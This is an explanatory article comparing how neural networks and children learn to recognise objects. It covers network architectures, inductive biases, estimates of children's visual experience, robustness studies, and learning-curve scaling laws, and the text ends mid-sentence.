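# Training data and built-in assumptions in machine vision compared with human vision

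## How networks and brains come to recognise images

Object recognition is the ability to say what a picture or scene contains, such as a dog or a cup. People do it without effort. Since about 2012, computers have done it with neural networks, which are large collections of simple units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections, called weights, change as the network works through example images, usually between a million and several billion. A child reliably recognises the things around it after a few years of ordinary looking, and nobody labels most of what it sees. Many researchers have concluded that machines learn to see inefficiently, and some add that they succeed only because engineers have built helpful assumptions about images into them. Whether these claims are right depends on how each system gets from light to a name and on what it has in place before the first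 image arrives.

### One photograph through two networks

A computer stores a colour photograph of a dog that is 256 pixels wide and 256 high as a table of 196,608 numbers, three for every pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue.

A convolutional network (CNN) begins with filters, which are small grids of weights. A filter might be three pixels by three, with one weight for each of three colours at each position, making 27 in all. The network lays the grid over one corner of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, which might be an edge from dark to light. The network then moves the grid along and repeats the sum with the same 27 weights, until it has a map of where the pattern occurs in the photograph. Serre (2019), in *Deep Learning*, a review for vision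 scientists, describes the standard parts that follow. The network sets negative sums to zero. Pooling then replaces each small neighbourhood of a map with its mean or maximum, which shrinks the map and makes the exact position of an edge matter less. The next layer runs new filters over the pooled maps and so responds to arrangements of edges, and later layers respond to larger arrangements. Finally, fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every input, turn the last maps into one score for each category.

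AlexNet, the CNN that started the present era, had eight such layers and about 60 million weights. In 2012 it won a contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and then tested on 50,000 new photographs. For 16.4% of these, its five highest-scoring categories did not include the right one. The best program of the year before, which was not a deep network, had failed on 25.8%.

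A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the photograph into square patches. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a ViT trained on video whose patches measure 8 by 8 pixels, so a 256-by-256 image is cut into 1,024 of them. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds further numbers that mark its position. In every layer, each patch then gathers information from all the others. The network uses the contents of two patches to compute how strongly one should draw on the other, then adds up the lists in those proportions. A patch of ear can draw on a patch of tail in the first layer, whereas a CNN combines information from opposite corners only after several rounds of filtering and pooling. Apart from the division into patches, little in the design favours treating neighbouring regions as belonging together, or a dog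 on the left as the same sort of thing as a dog on the right, so a ViT has to learn these regularities from its training images. After the last layer, a final set of weights produces the category scores, as in a CNN.

### Training, with labels and without

A new network of either kind starts with random weights, so its scores for the dog photograph mean nothing. During training, a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct category. If the probability is spread evenly over 1,000 categories, "dog" gets 0.001 and the error is about 6.9. When "dog" gets 0.9, the error is about 0.1. Backpropagation then works backward through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and by how much. The training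 program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this process with the next photographs, usually going through the whole collection many times.

This is supervised training, in which someone has to label every image, for example as "dog". Serre attributes the need for very large labelled collections to this method, because setting the many free weights in every layer requires a dataset on the scale of ImageNet, which has a little over a million images.

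Self-supervised learning takes its training targets from the images themselves rather than from labels. Early versions had networks colour in grey photographs, fill holes or reassemble jigsaws of image patches. Networks trained without labels have improved since 2019, when Serre judged that they did vastly worse than networks trained with them. Aw and colleagues describe self-supervised networks that account for neural activity and behaviour in primates as well as the earlier labelled networks, or better. Two methods are now common. One gives the network different views of the same picture, such as two crops with altered colours, and adjusts the weights until the outputs agree. The other hides part of the input and scores the network on how well it fills the gap. Aw and colleagues give their ViT one whole video frame and only 10% of the patches of a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds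 later. The error is the squared difference between the predicted second frame and the real one.

A network that has learned in this way has no output for the word "dog", so it needs a further stage. After the general training on a large collection, called pretraining, engineers freeze the network's weights and fit a small final stage, the readout, on labelled examples of the task they care about. Networks pretrained with labels can be reused in a similar way. Serre reports that most researchers with a new recognition task keep the convolutional layers of an ImageNet network and retrain only the layers on top. The readout can often be trained with few labels, since it only has to find which mixture of existing features goes with which name. Any comparison with a child therefore involves both the number of images used in pretraining and the number of labels used in the readout, and a network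 can need few labels but millions of images. Aw and colleagues also object that a separate labelled readout for each task is an implausible model of childhood learning, because children apply what they have learned to new tasks without one.

Engineers measure success on images that they kept out of training. These normally come from the same source as the training images, with similar framing and viewpoints. A difference between the training images and the test images is called a distribution shift, and test images that differ in this way are out-of-distribution. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, describe a detector trained on ordinary photographs that had to find a sofa in computer-generated scenes. As the camera moved around the sofa, the detector's score ranged from 0.1 to a perfect 1.0. They suspect that the training photographs showed sofas mostly from a few angles. The detector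 dates from the mid-2010s, but the distinction matters for every later comparison, since a system can be excellent on familiar kinds of image and poor on others.

### From the retina to inferotemporal cortex

Neuroscientists usually compare networks with one part of human vision, which DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) call core object recognition in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* This is the ability to name an object in under 200 milliseconds, with no hint of what or where it will be, despite changes in its position, size, pose, lighting and background. These changes make the task hard because a list of stored patterns is not enough. Almost every time we see a cup, it produces a pattern on the retina that the eye has never received before.

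The brain recognises objects mainly in the ventral stream, a chain of areas along the underside of the brain. Signals leave the retina, pass through a relay in the thalamus called the lateral geniculate nucleus, and reach primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. From there they go through areas V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT). Each area responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and a first wave of activity reaches IT roughly 100 milliseconds after the light arrives. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* summarises recordings showing that neurons in V1 respond to short line segments at particular orientations, while some in the front part of IT respond to whole objects or faces. But DiCarlo and colleagues stress that the typical IT neuron responds to many different objects, and that the pattern of activity across the population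 encodes an object's identity. A weighted sum of the firing rates of a few hundred IT neurons, the same operation as a network's readout, is enough to tell which object was shown, even when its position, size or background has changed. Most of these recordings come from macaque monkeys, and the match between monkey IT and the corresponding human region is likely but not firmly established.

Serre traces the likeness between this chain of areas and a CNN to models of visual cortex, which from 1980 onward contained shared filters, rectification and pooling that engineers later adopted. Those models learned differently from modern networks. Their filters adapted, without labels, to patterns common in natural scenes, whereas a CNN learns from error signals that travel backward through every layer. Neuroscientists have long thought such signals implausible in a brain, although some approximations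 seem less so. A trained CNN may therefore resemble the ventral stream even though the two learned in quite different ways, and we can infer little about how much data one needs from how much the other needs.

### What a learner assumes

Every learner has to generalise beyond its examples, and the examples alone cannot determine how. An inductive bias, or built-in assumption, is present in a learner before it sees data and makes it prefer some solutions over others. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, a 2025 review, quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of inductive bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples.

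Suppose two learners are given the same three pictures of black silhouettes on white. Two show a cup on the left and are labelled "cup". The third shows a shoe on the right and is labelled "not cup". Both learners are then given a fourth picture, with a cup on the right. The first learner compares pictures pixel by pixel and copies the label of the closest match. The new cup's dark pixels overlap the shoe's and none of the old cups', so it labels the picture "not cup". The second learner slides each stored silhouette to the position where it best fits the new one. An old cup fits best, so it labels the picture "cup". Both learners label the original three pictures correctly, but they disagree on the fourth because they have different built-in assumptions about whether position matters.

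A learner without any assumptions would do worse than either. There are 2^N ways to divide N possible pictures into cups and non-cups, and 2^(N−3) of these agree with the three labels. Exactly half of those call the fourth picture a cup, so the learner has no reason to prefer either answer and can only repeat the labels it was given. Hernandez-Garcia (2020) makes the same point in *Rethinking supervised learning* using the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other on new cases when averaged over all possible problems. An assumption helps only when it suits the problem. If the labels had meant "left side of the shelf" and "right side of the shelf", the sliding learner would have failed.

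A CNN resembles the sliding learner because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image. A ViT has fewer built-in assumptions. Training can also add assumptions. For example, requiring a network to give matching outputs for two crops of a photograph builds in the assumption that cropping does not change what the photograph shows. For animals, Aw and colleagues separate innate learning machinery (the brain's wiring plan and its learning rules) from innate content, such as a ready-made concept of an object. Evidence for innate machinery is not necessarily evidence for innate content, or the reverse.

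### The claim and the people who dispute it

The claim under examination is that machines need both more training data and stronger built-in assumptions than people do. Writers often treat these needs as one, but data and assumptions can substitute for each other. The pixel-matching learner above would have answered correctly if it had also been trained on a labelled cup on the right. To recognise cups anywhere, it would need labelled cups in a great many places, while the sliding learner needs none of these extra examples. So a network with few assumptions may need an enormous collection of images, while one with strong assumptions may need only a small collection. It is a mistake to combine the first network's need for data with the second's hand-made design and attribute both to machine vision in general.

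Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, show that built-in assumptions can partly substitute for training data. They built an 11-layer network whose spatial filters are fixed edge detectors. The network learns only how to mix the filters' outputs, without labels, by keeping the mixtures that vary most across natural images. The researchers then showed people a set of images that drove one unit of the network either strongly or weakly, and asked them to pick the matching set from two options. Guessing gives 50%. People matched correctly 68% of the time for the network before any learning, 87% after it had processed 10,000 images, and 96% for a conventional network trained with labels on the full million. The design alone therefore explains part of the result, and a modest number of images explains much of the rest. This test measures whether people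 can make sense of the features, not how accurately the network names objects. The researchers also tried the unlabelled stage as preparation for labelled training. With 1,000 images, it made the network better at predicting activity in human visual cortex than labelled training alone. With 10,000, the two were about equal, so the assumption built into the unlabelled stage helped most when images were scarce.

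The best-known statement of the claim comes from a cognitive science paper, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), in which Lake, Ullman and colleagues wrote that "people learn a lot more from a lot less". Their examples were handwritten characters, which a person can learn to recognise after seeing one once, and a video game in which a network scored less than a tenth as much as a professional despite playing for 924 hours to the professional's two. (Later networks came close to the professional's score, with far more practice.) The usual wording of the claim obscures their view that people have strong early assumptions, for instance about objects and physical events, and that networks have too few. A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the player brought years of experience and the network began from nothing. They agreed and said this was their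 point, since people never start from scratch and machines should not either.

Computer-vision researchers have made a narrower case. Yuille and Liu complained that almost all deep networks needed annotated images, and that no dataset could represent the variety of the real world. They credited learning from few examples only to people "above a critical age", and suggested that a child who already knows many objects may build new ones from familiar parts, much as a pretrained network does. Yena Han and colleagues at MIT studied how people recognise an unfamiliar object at new sizes and positions. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *bridging gap between human and machine vision* describes learning from very few examples as a huge difference between people and deep networks. Two 2026 papers, by Passi and colleagues and by Aw and colleagues, still open with the data half of the claim.

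Some researchers put more weight on training data than on built-in assumptions. Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared many networks with people on altered images and found that training on larger datasets helped much more than learning strategies borrowed from biology. Their summary in Machine Learning for Science (2022) cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who holds that building human ideas about thinking into machines does not help in the long run. On this view, networks can do without many built-in assumptions if they have enough images. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), a commentary on a critique by Bowers and colleagues, attributes the networks' failures as models of human vision largely to standard image collections and training routines, and recommends data closer to what an animal receives.

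Hernandez-Garcia disputes how the comparison portrays human vision. People take in a continuous stream of sights, sounds and touch, which researchers tend to undercount, and parents point at things and name them. People also recognise things less well when what they see differs from their experience. Faces, for example, are much harder to recognise upside down. Most importantly, evolution has adapted the brain over millions of years, and Hernandez-Garcia likens the result to a pretrained model. Lake and colleagues would accept most of this, since they also deny that people start as blank slates. They conclude that machines should start with more built in, whereas Hernandez-Garcia concludes that researchers should expect less of a network that starts from random weights, because training one is closer to rerunning evolution than to teaching an adult a new word.

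## Counting the visual experience of children and networks

To test whether people learn to see from less data than networks do, researchers have to estimate how much a child has seen. A network's training data is on record, but it can be counted in two ways. VGG-19, a CNN from 2014, learned from 1.28 million labelled photographs and was trained on each one 74 times, which makes about 95 million image presentations. Neither figure is obviously the right one to compare with a child's experience. Engineers usually crop, flip or recolour each photograph afresh on every pass (data augmentation), so the passes are not exact repeats, but a learner still learns less from 74 crops of one dog than from photographs of 74 dogs.

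A child's visual input can be counted in several ways because it does not arrive as separate pictures. The eyes move in jumps, and people take in most visual information during the pauses between jumps, called fixations. One can count a child's fixations, its waking hours, the different objects it has seen, or the times someone has named one of them. Depending on the measure, a child can have far more visual experience than a network or far less.

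*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) cites head-camera research showing that toddlers see very few objects of any one category but see those few very often. A child may know three cups and have looked at them thousands of times. In contrast, ImageNet has roughly 1,280 photographs for each of its 1,000 categories, and most of these photographs show different objects.

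Spoken names are even scarcer. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that children of about two often need to hear an object named only once before they apply the name correctly to new examples, whereas name learning before the first birthday is slow and full of errors. The two-year-old has already had two years of visual experience, so learning from a single naming is more like fitting a readout than training a network from random weights. Hernandez-Garcia also counts less direct signals as supervision. Adults teach broad words such as "dog" before the names of breeds, and the stability of a scene from one moment to the next is evidence that the object in it has stayed the same. If such signals count as labels, nobody can say how many a child has received.

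Pixels are no better as a common unit. VGG-19 takes in a square of 224 by 224 pixels, with the same resolution throughout. Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that human vision is sharp and coloured at the centre of gaze but blurry and nearly colour-blind toward the edge. One fixation covers far more of the world than a typical photograph, but most of it in poor detail.

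### A five-year-old's experience in images

Huber and colleagues took the fixation as the nearest human counterpart to a still photograph and estimated how many fixations a person has made by a given age. They multiplied the seconds a person has spent awake by the number of fixations per second. Their youngest group, aged 4 to 6, had a mean age of 5.13 years. From published sleep records they put the waking time of such a child at 99.41 million seconds, or about 27,600 hours. Children of this age hold each fixation for about 390 milliseconds when they look over a picture, which gives 1 ÷ 0.39 = 2.56 fixations per second. The product is

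99.41 million × 2.56 ≈ 254.5 million fixations.

This is the highest of their four counts. A child who stares at a plate for ten seconds makes about 25 fixations and sees one plate, so the researchers also divided the total to allow for views that hardly change:

- One new image about every second: 254.5 million ÷ 3 ≈ 84.8 million.
- One about every eight seconds: 254.5 million ÷ 24 ≈ 10.6 million.
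- One every minute: 254.5 million ÷ 60 ≈ 4.2 million.

They consider the two middle counts the reasonable ones. The lowest is mislabelled as one image per minute, when it is one image per 60 fixations, or about every 23 seconds. One image per waking minute would give 1.66 million images (99.41 million waking seconds ÷ 60). The waking time also looks high. It works out at 14.7 hours a day over five years, yet the same paper gives 11.5 hours a day for babies in their first year. With 12 waking hours a day, the highest count would fall to about 207 million. These errors matter less than the spread, since the highest published count for the same child is 60 times the lowest.

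There is also no reason in principle to count only fixations. An ordinary video camera records 30 frames a second, and at that rate the five-year-old has seen about three billion frames, not far short of the 3.6 billion photographs in the largest training set in the study. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, but that may be useful. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* describes a leading theory of how toddlers learn to recognise an object from any side, in which the brain keeps the features that stay stable while the view slowly changes. Such a learner would get something from every frame.

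### Children, adults and five networks on distorted photographs

Huber and colleagues wanted these counts because they had tested people and networks on the same task. Robustness to distorted images should be low in young children and grow with age if it comes from sheer exposure, but should appear early if it comes from good built-in assumptions or efficient processing.

The researchers tested 146 children aged 4 to 15, from 17 schools in Bern, and nine adults, who completed 23,474 trials in total. On each trial, a photograph appeared for 300 milliseconds, then a square of visual noise (a mask) replaced it for another 300 milliseconds to limit further processing of the image. The participant then pointed to one of 16 icons on a sheet, such as a knife or a bear, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each participant took part in one of three experiments. In one, the researchers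 turned 0, 10, 20 or 35% of the pixels in grey photographs black or white. Another used four strengths of "eidolon" distortion, which shifts small parts of an image so that it looks smeared. The third used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

All the networks were CNNs. ResNeXt was trained on 1.3 million images, BiT-M on 14 million, SWSL on 940 million and SWAG on 3.6 billion. The researchers chose these four as the most robust CNNs at each scale, and added VGG-19 because vision scientists have studied it so much. No network received extra training on the distortions.

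On undistorted photographs, the networks were right 96 to 100% of the time, about as often as adults, while the 4- to 6-year-olds were right 71% of the time in one experiment and 77% in the other. When noise changed 35% of the pixels, VGG-19 and ResNeXt, which were trained on ImageNet alone, fell to 7.5%, barely above guessing, while the youngest children got 31% and adults 53%. BiT-M reached 59% and SWAG 76%. Under the strongest eidolon distortion, however, SWAG got 23%, below both the youngest children at 29% and adults at 55%.

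Small differences between these figures are weak evidence, because each network was tested on only 80 images per condition and the 95% intervals that Huber and colleagues report are about half as wide as their formula gives. The gap between young children and the two ImageNet networks under heavy noise is large enough that it remains clear when the intervals are corrected.

The table compares visual experience with mean accuracy over the two harder levels of each distortion. The lower count of experience is one image about every eight seconds for people and the number of distinct training images for networks. The higher count is every fixation for people and the number of distinct images multiplied by the number of training passes for networks.

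| | Lower count | Higher count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 10.6 million | 254 million | 43% |
| Ages 7–9 | 16.9 million | 405 million | 56% |
| Ages 10–12 | 23.8 million | 571 million | 57% |
| Ages 13–15 | 32.4 million | 779 million | 64% |
| Adults | 84.3 million | 2.02 billion | 67% |
| VGG-19 | 1.28 million | 95 million | 13% |
| ResNeXt | 1.28 million | 115 million | 28% |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million | 51% |
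| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million | 49% |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion | 66% |

The best-known comparison in the study is between SWAG and the 13- to 15-year-olds, whose accuracies nearly match (0.659 and 0.642). By that age a person has made about 779 million fixations, while SWAG had processed 7.2 billion images, more than nine times as many. Counting one new image a second instead lowers the teenager's total to 259 million and raises the ratio to about 28. Counting video frames gives the teenager about 8.2 billion, more than the network. The overall accuracies are close because two large differences cancel out. SWAG beat the teenagers by more than 20 points at both of the harder noise levels but lost to them on the eidolons, by 30 points at the strongest level.

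BiT-M complicates the view that children need less input than networks. Its 14 million distinct images fall between the lower counts for the two youngest groups, and its accuracy falls between theirs, which puts it on the human curve. If every fixation and every training pass counts, BiT-M had about as much input as an eight-year-old and scored five points lower. If a child gets a new image every second, the five-year-old has seen six times as many images as BiT-M's whole collection and does worse. Huber and colleagues conclude that people are more data-efficient whichever way one counts, but they note BiT-M as an exception when input is measured by collection size. The comparison with the ImageNet networks is stronger evidence for their conclusion. A five-year-old who gets a new image every second has had about as much input as VGG-19 or ResNeXt and scores 15 to 30 points higher.

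Whether children are already robust at five depends on how robustness is measured. The youngest group did worse than adults at every level of distortion, but it also did worse on clean photographs. Huber and colleagues therefore also divided each group's accuracy on distorted images by its accuracy on clean ones. At 20% noise the youngest children kept 82% of their clean accuracy and adults 75%; at 35% noise the figures were 43% and 55%. They conclude that robustness is essentially in place by five and that children then become familiar with more categories. Consistent with this, the youngest children were nearly as good as adults on aeroplanes but recognised only 36% of clean clock photographs, against 97% for adults. However, the ratio can overstate the robustness of a weak observer. As the researchers acknowledge, someone who guessed on every image would score a perfect 1, because distortion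 would not lower their accuracy. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites work in which recognition in clutter, noise and unusual lighting does not become adult-like before the age of ten.

Experience changed the children's strategy much less than their accuracy. On the pictures with conflicting cues, the 4- to 6-year-olds followed shape in 88% of the decisions that matched either cue, and adults in 97%. VGG-19 followed shape in 8%, and BiT-M, the highest of the networks, in 57%. Children and adults also tended to fail on the same distorted images. Error consistency, which is 0 when two observers share no more errors than their accuracies predict and 1 when they agree completely, averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between people and networks. So a network trained on billions of images can reach a teenager's accuracy while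 still relying less on shape and making different errors.

Huber and colleagues suggest several reasons why a child might learn more from each image. Children choose where to look, they touch what they see, and each view leads smoothly into the next. They may also start with better built-in assumptions, which evolution would have favoured if a lifetime is too short to gather as many images as the robust networks need. Huber and colleagues also suggest that the brain may recombine stored memories into new training examples during sleep and imagination. If so, counting fixations would understate the number of examples a child learns from, much as 1.28 million understates the number of images VGG-19 processed. The study could not test this because it measured only external input.

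### Preschoolers and outlines shown for a tenth of a second

Vlad Ayzenberg and researchers from Emory University tested younger children on a harder task in *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (*Science Advances*, July 2025). Children as young as three identified objects shown for 100 milliseconds, with masks before and after, even when the images were sparse or disrupted. A range of networks, some modelled on biology and some built purely for accuracy, performed worse than the children. Networks matched them only after receiving more object examples than a child could experience. According to Temple University (2025), where Ayzenberg works, the only models that outperformed the children had more visual experience than a human could have.

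In *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, a conference version of the work, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) tested 128 children aged 3 to 5 on outline drawings with complete, perturbed or partly deleted contours. Each drawing appeared for 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the child chose between two answers, so chance was 50%. Four- and five-year-olds beat chance in every condition at every duration. Three-year-olds did so at every duration for complete outlines, but only at 200 milliseconds for perturbed outlines and only at 250 milliseconds for partly deleted ones.

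The biologically motivated networks began with a stage that imitates V1, and some were recurrent, meaning that later activity feeds back into earlier processing. They were trained on ecoset, 1.5 million images chosen to reflect the categories that matter to people, or on a version of it with altered textures. The other networks, a vision transformer and a modern CNN called ConvNeXt, were built for accuracy and trained on 14 million images. For every pair of objects, the researchers trained a classifier on each network's features for ordinary photographs and tested it on the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier with 5 to 300 photographs and kept the best result.

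Even so, the networks mostly matched only the three-year-olds, and only at the fastest speeds or on deleted contours. Networks trained on more images did not always do better. A recurrent network with 55 million weights and 1.5 million training images did as well as ConvNeXt, or better, although ConvNeXt had 198 million weights and nine times the images. Because the two also differ in design, this shows only that the larger collection was not enough to put ConvNeXt ahead.

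Whether a network has seen more than a child could depends on how visual experience is counted. At the rates Huber and colleagues use, a three-year-old has made roughly 150 million fixations, or has seen about 6 million images if a new one comes about every eight seconds. The 14 million images used to train ConvNeXt fall within that range. The networks that failed in 2024 had therefore received a plausible amount of experience for a preschooler, and their failure is evidence that the children made better use of it. It is weaker evidence about outlines themselves, because a preschooler has probably spent many hours with drawings in picture books, while the classifiers had seen only photographs.

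### Conditions for a fair comparison

Firestone uses a distinction from linguistics to explain how comparisons go wrong. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys without seeming to care where they land, yet they look longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface. They expect things to fall, but their poor hand control hides this. A network can also fail a test despite having the knowledge being tested. Firestone suggests putting humanlike limits on the machine, putting machinelike limits on people, and adapting the task to each side so that it requires the same knowledge. A difference that remains after these changes is more likely to be a real difference in competence. For example, a chimpanzee raised with sign language, which needs no human vocal tract, still failed to learn its grammar.

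Viewing time is the limit that researchers most often have to match. Unlimited viewing favours people, who can move their eyes and let later brain areas feed back to earlier ones, whereas most of the networks in these studies pass each image through their layers once. A very short exposure with a mask favours the network, which still receives every pixel. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* used 200 milliseconds because processing in the human visual system is probably still mostly one-way at that point, and added a 50-millisecond condition near the limit of conscious perception. Response time matters as well. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* found that people gave up accuracy for speed on images altered in colour, blur or noise, so there is no single human score to compare networks with. Timing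 may not explain every difference, however. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) considered whether people and networks err on different images only because slower processes such as memory have time to intervene. Their title, *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, indicates that the differences begin before then.

The choice of task and answer options can favour either networks or people. A test with all 1,000 ImageNet labels favours the network, because they include more than a hundred dog breeds, which the network has been trained to recognise and most people cannot name. People would have the advantage if they chose from 16 options while the network chose from 1,000. Huber and colleagues grouped the ImageNet labels into 16 everyday categories and used the same categories for both. Very young children also need a task that doesn't require speech,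 because a toddler may recognise a cup but be unable to say so. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes a task in which the child hears a name and picks the matching object from a small array.

The choice of images can by itself create a gap between people and machines. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs step by step until more than half of the human participants failed to name the object. At the last step, people's accuracy dropped by 0.71 on average, while that of the computer models dropped by 0.14 on the same crops. The earlier team inferred that human vision uses features that the models lack, but they had chosen the crops by where people fail. When Funke and colleagues let a network search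 for its own smallest recognisable crops, its accuracy dropped by 0.99. Both people and the network have a sharp threshold, but they depend on different parts of the image. In the Bern study, the researchers kept only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, to spare the children frustration. This gives people a slight advantage, as do the unlimited time to answer and the viewing time of 300 milliseconds, up from 200 in the original version of the task. Tiredness and distraction among the four-year-olds lower the human scores.

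Comparisons also go wrong when researchers don't measure human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" for scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do, which makes them look worse than they are. The opposite error is to infer too much from a machine's high score. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones. The network scored 99.95% on new images of the same kind, compared with 88% for people, but dropped almost to chance when the lines changed in width or colour.

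Prior knowledge is the hardest condition to equalise. Comparing an adult with a network that starts from random weights favours the adult, as in the video game that Lake and colleagues described. Funke and colleagues had this problem with puzzles that require working out from examples what separates two groups of images, such as whether the shapes in an image are the same or different. Their network, trained on only 1,000 images, did worse on same-different puzzles than on spatial ones. They did not take this as evidence of a difference from human vision, because people have long practice in such judgements and might show the same weakness if they had to learn both kinds from scratch. Pretraining the network on ordinary photographs reduces the imbalance, but those photographs should then be counted as part of its visual experience, as a child's earlier fixations are. Huber and colleagues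 tested several ages, which shows how performance grows with experience, but even their youngest participants were four, which is late for developmental research. The count of fixations also leaves out whatever evolution had provided before the first one.

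## Why learning from images takes so many examples, and what an assumption saves

Anything built into a learner before its first image, whether by evolution or by an engineer, can be measured by how many more training images the learner would need to do equally well without it. Estimating that number requires knowing why images are hard to learn from and how fast errors fall as the training set grows.

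### Distances between pictures

Copying the label of the most similar old picture, as the pixel-matching learner did with the silhouettes, works when the collection contains a close match for any new picture. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the standard test collection MNIST, is a point in a space with 784 axes, one for each pixel. Favero (2025) explains in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that the typical distance between neighbouring points in a space with d axes shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of points. Halving the distance therefore takes 2^d times as many points. With ten axes the multiplier is 1,024, and with 784 it has 237 digits. A learner that assumes only that the right answer changes gradually as the picture changes can't, in general, reduce its error any faster than this.

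Real pictures occupy a small part of the space of possible images, since random pixels almost never look like anything. But Favero cites estimates that visual data still vary along tens or hundreds of independent directions. Even with 30 directions, halving the typical distance between a new picture and its nearest training example would take about a billion times as many examples.

A single object accounts for much of this variety. Photographing one cup in 100 positions, at 10 sizes, from 36 angles and in 10 kinds of light produces 360,000 different pictures, all with the same background.

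Pixel distance is also a poor guide to which differences matter. If a black vertical line 20 pixels high and one pixel wide moves one pixel to the right on a white page, 20 pixels turn white and 20 turn black, so the two pictures differ at 40 pixels. A blank page differs from the original at only 20. A learner that compares pixels will therefore treat the blank page as the better match unless labelled examples or a built-in assumption correct it.

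### Learning curves and their exponents

Networks need far fewer images than these calculations suggest, so they must exploit some structure that the calculations leave out. Engineers measure their progress by training the same network on larger and larger collections and plotting its error on new images. Over a wide middle range, the curve usually follows a power law:

error ≈ A × n^(−a)

Here n is the number of training images, A sets the overall level of the error and the exponent a sets how quickly the error falls as n grows. Halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as many images, which is 4 times as many when a is 0.5, 16 times when it is 0.25 and 1,024 times when it is 0.1. Going from 10% error to 2.5% takes two halvings, so for the same three exponents it takes 16, 256 and about a million times as many images.

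The power law fails when a network has very few training images, because it can only guess, and when it has very many, because its error levels off at a floor. A constant B added to the formula represents this floor. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) gives mislabelled images as a likely cause. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) plots ImageNet error against the computing power used in training and also finds a power law that levels off above zero.

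D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, measured exponents for three kinds of network on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR collections contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories. A ResNet is a CNN with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. The number in brackets is the factor by which the collection must grow to halve the error.

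| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 0.55 (3.5) | 0.25 (16) | 0.16 (76) |
| ResNet | 0.69 (2.7) | 0.56 (3.4) | 0.37 (6.5) |
| ViT | 0.54 (3.6) | 0.21 (27) | 0.12 (320) |

Every network learns more slowly as the task gets harder. When the exponent is low, a small uncertainty in it makes a large difference to the number of examples needed. The ViT's exponent of 0.12 has an estimated variability of 0.04 either way, so halving its error could take anywhere from 76 to about 5,800 times as many examples.

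How fast the error falls as images are added also depends on the kind of image. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) reports an exponent of 0.62 for a ResNet trained on 900 to 9,000 pictures of plants, against 0.35 in earlier work with ResNets on ImageNet. Ten times as many images would cut the error to about a quarter for the plants but only to a little under half for ImageNet. The likely reasons are that plants of one class vary less than the members of an ImageNet category, that ImageNet's objects appear in natural surroundings, and that about 5% of the labels in early versions of ImageNet were wrong.

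Exponents also depend on how researchers fit the curve. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes work that found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the domain, and other work that added an error floor to the formula and found 0.3 and 0.7. A flattening curve can fit either slow progress toward zero error or faster progress toward a floor, and the two fits give very different forecasts for a dataset ten times the size. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that the exponent can change with the training regime and data preparation, and that the power law itself may sometimes be an artefact of overly constrained fits. It is therefore safest to use an exponent only within the range where it was measured.

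The formula also treats every new image as equally informative. Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* by training ViTs without labels on subsets of seven collections. They held the total number of image presentations fixed, so a smaller subset meant more repetition. On ImageNet, using about half of the images lowered accuracy by 4.65 percentage points at 100 million presentations. But on 51 million satellite images, a random 1.5% gave 92.2% accuracy at 200 million presentations, while the full collection gave 89.1%. On first-person video, a sixteenth of the frames scored 1.1 points higher than the full set at 400 million presentations. They trained each network only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, first-person video is much closer than ImageNet to what a child sees, so this result is a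 reason to doubt that a child learns in proportion to its 250 million fixations.

### What invariance is worth

Suppose a learner already knows that shifting a picture doesn't change what it shows. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, worked out exactly how much such knowledge saves for one family of methods. Kernel regression predicts a value for a new input by adding up its similarities to the training inputs, with a weight for each. For rules with a given smoothness s, they proved that the best achievable error is proportional to

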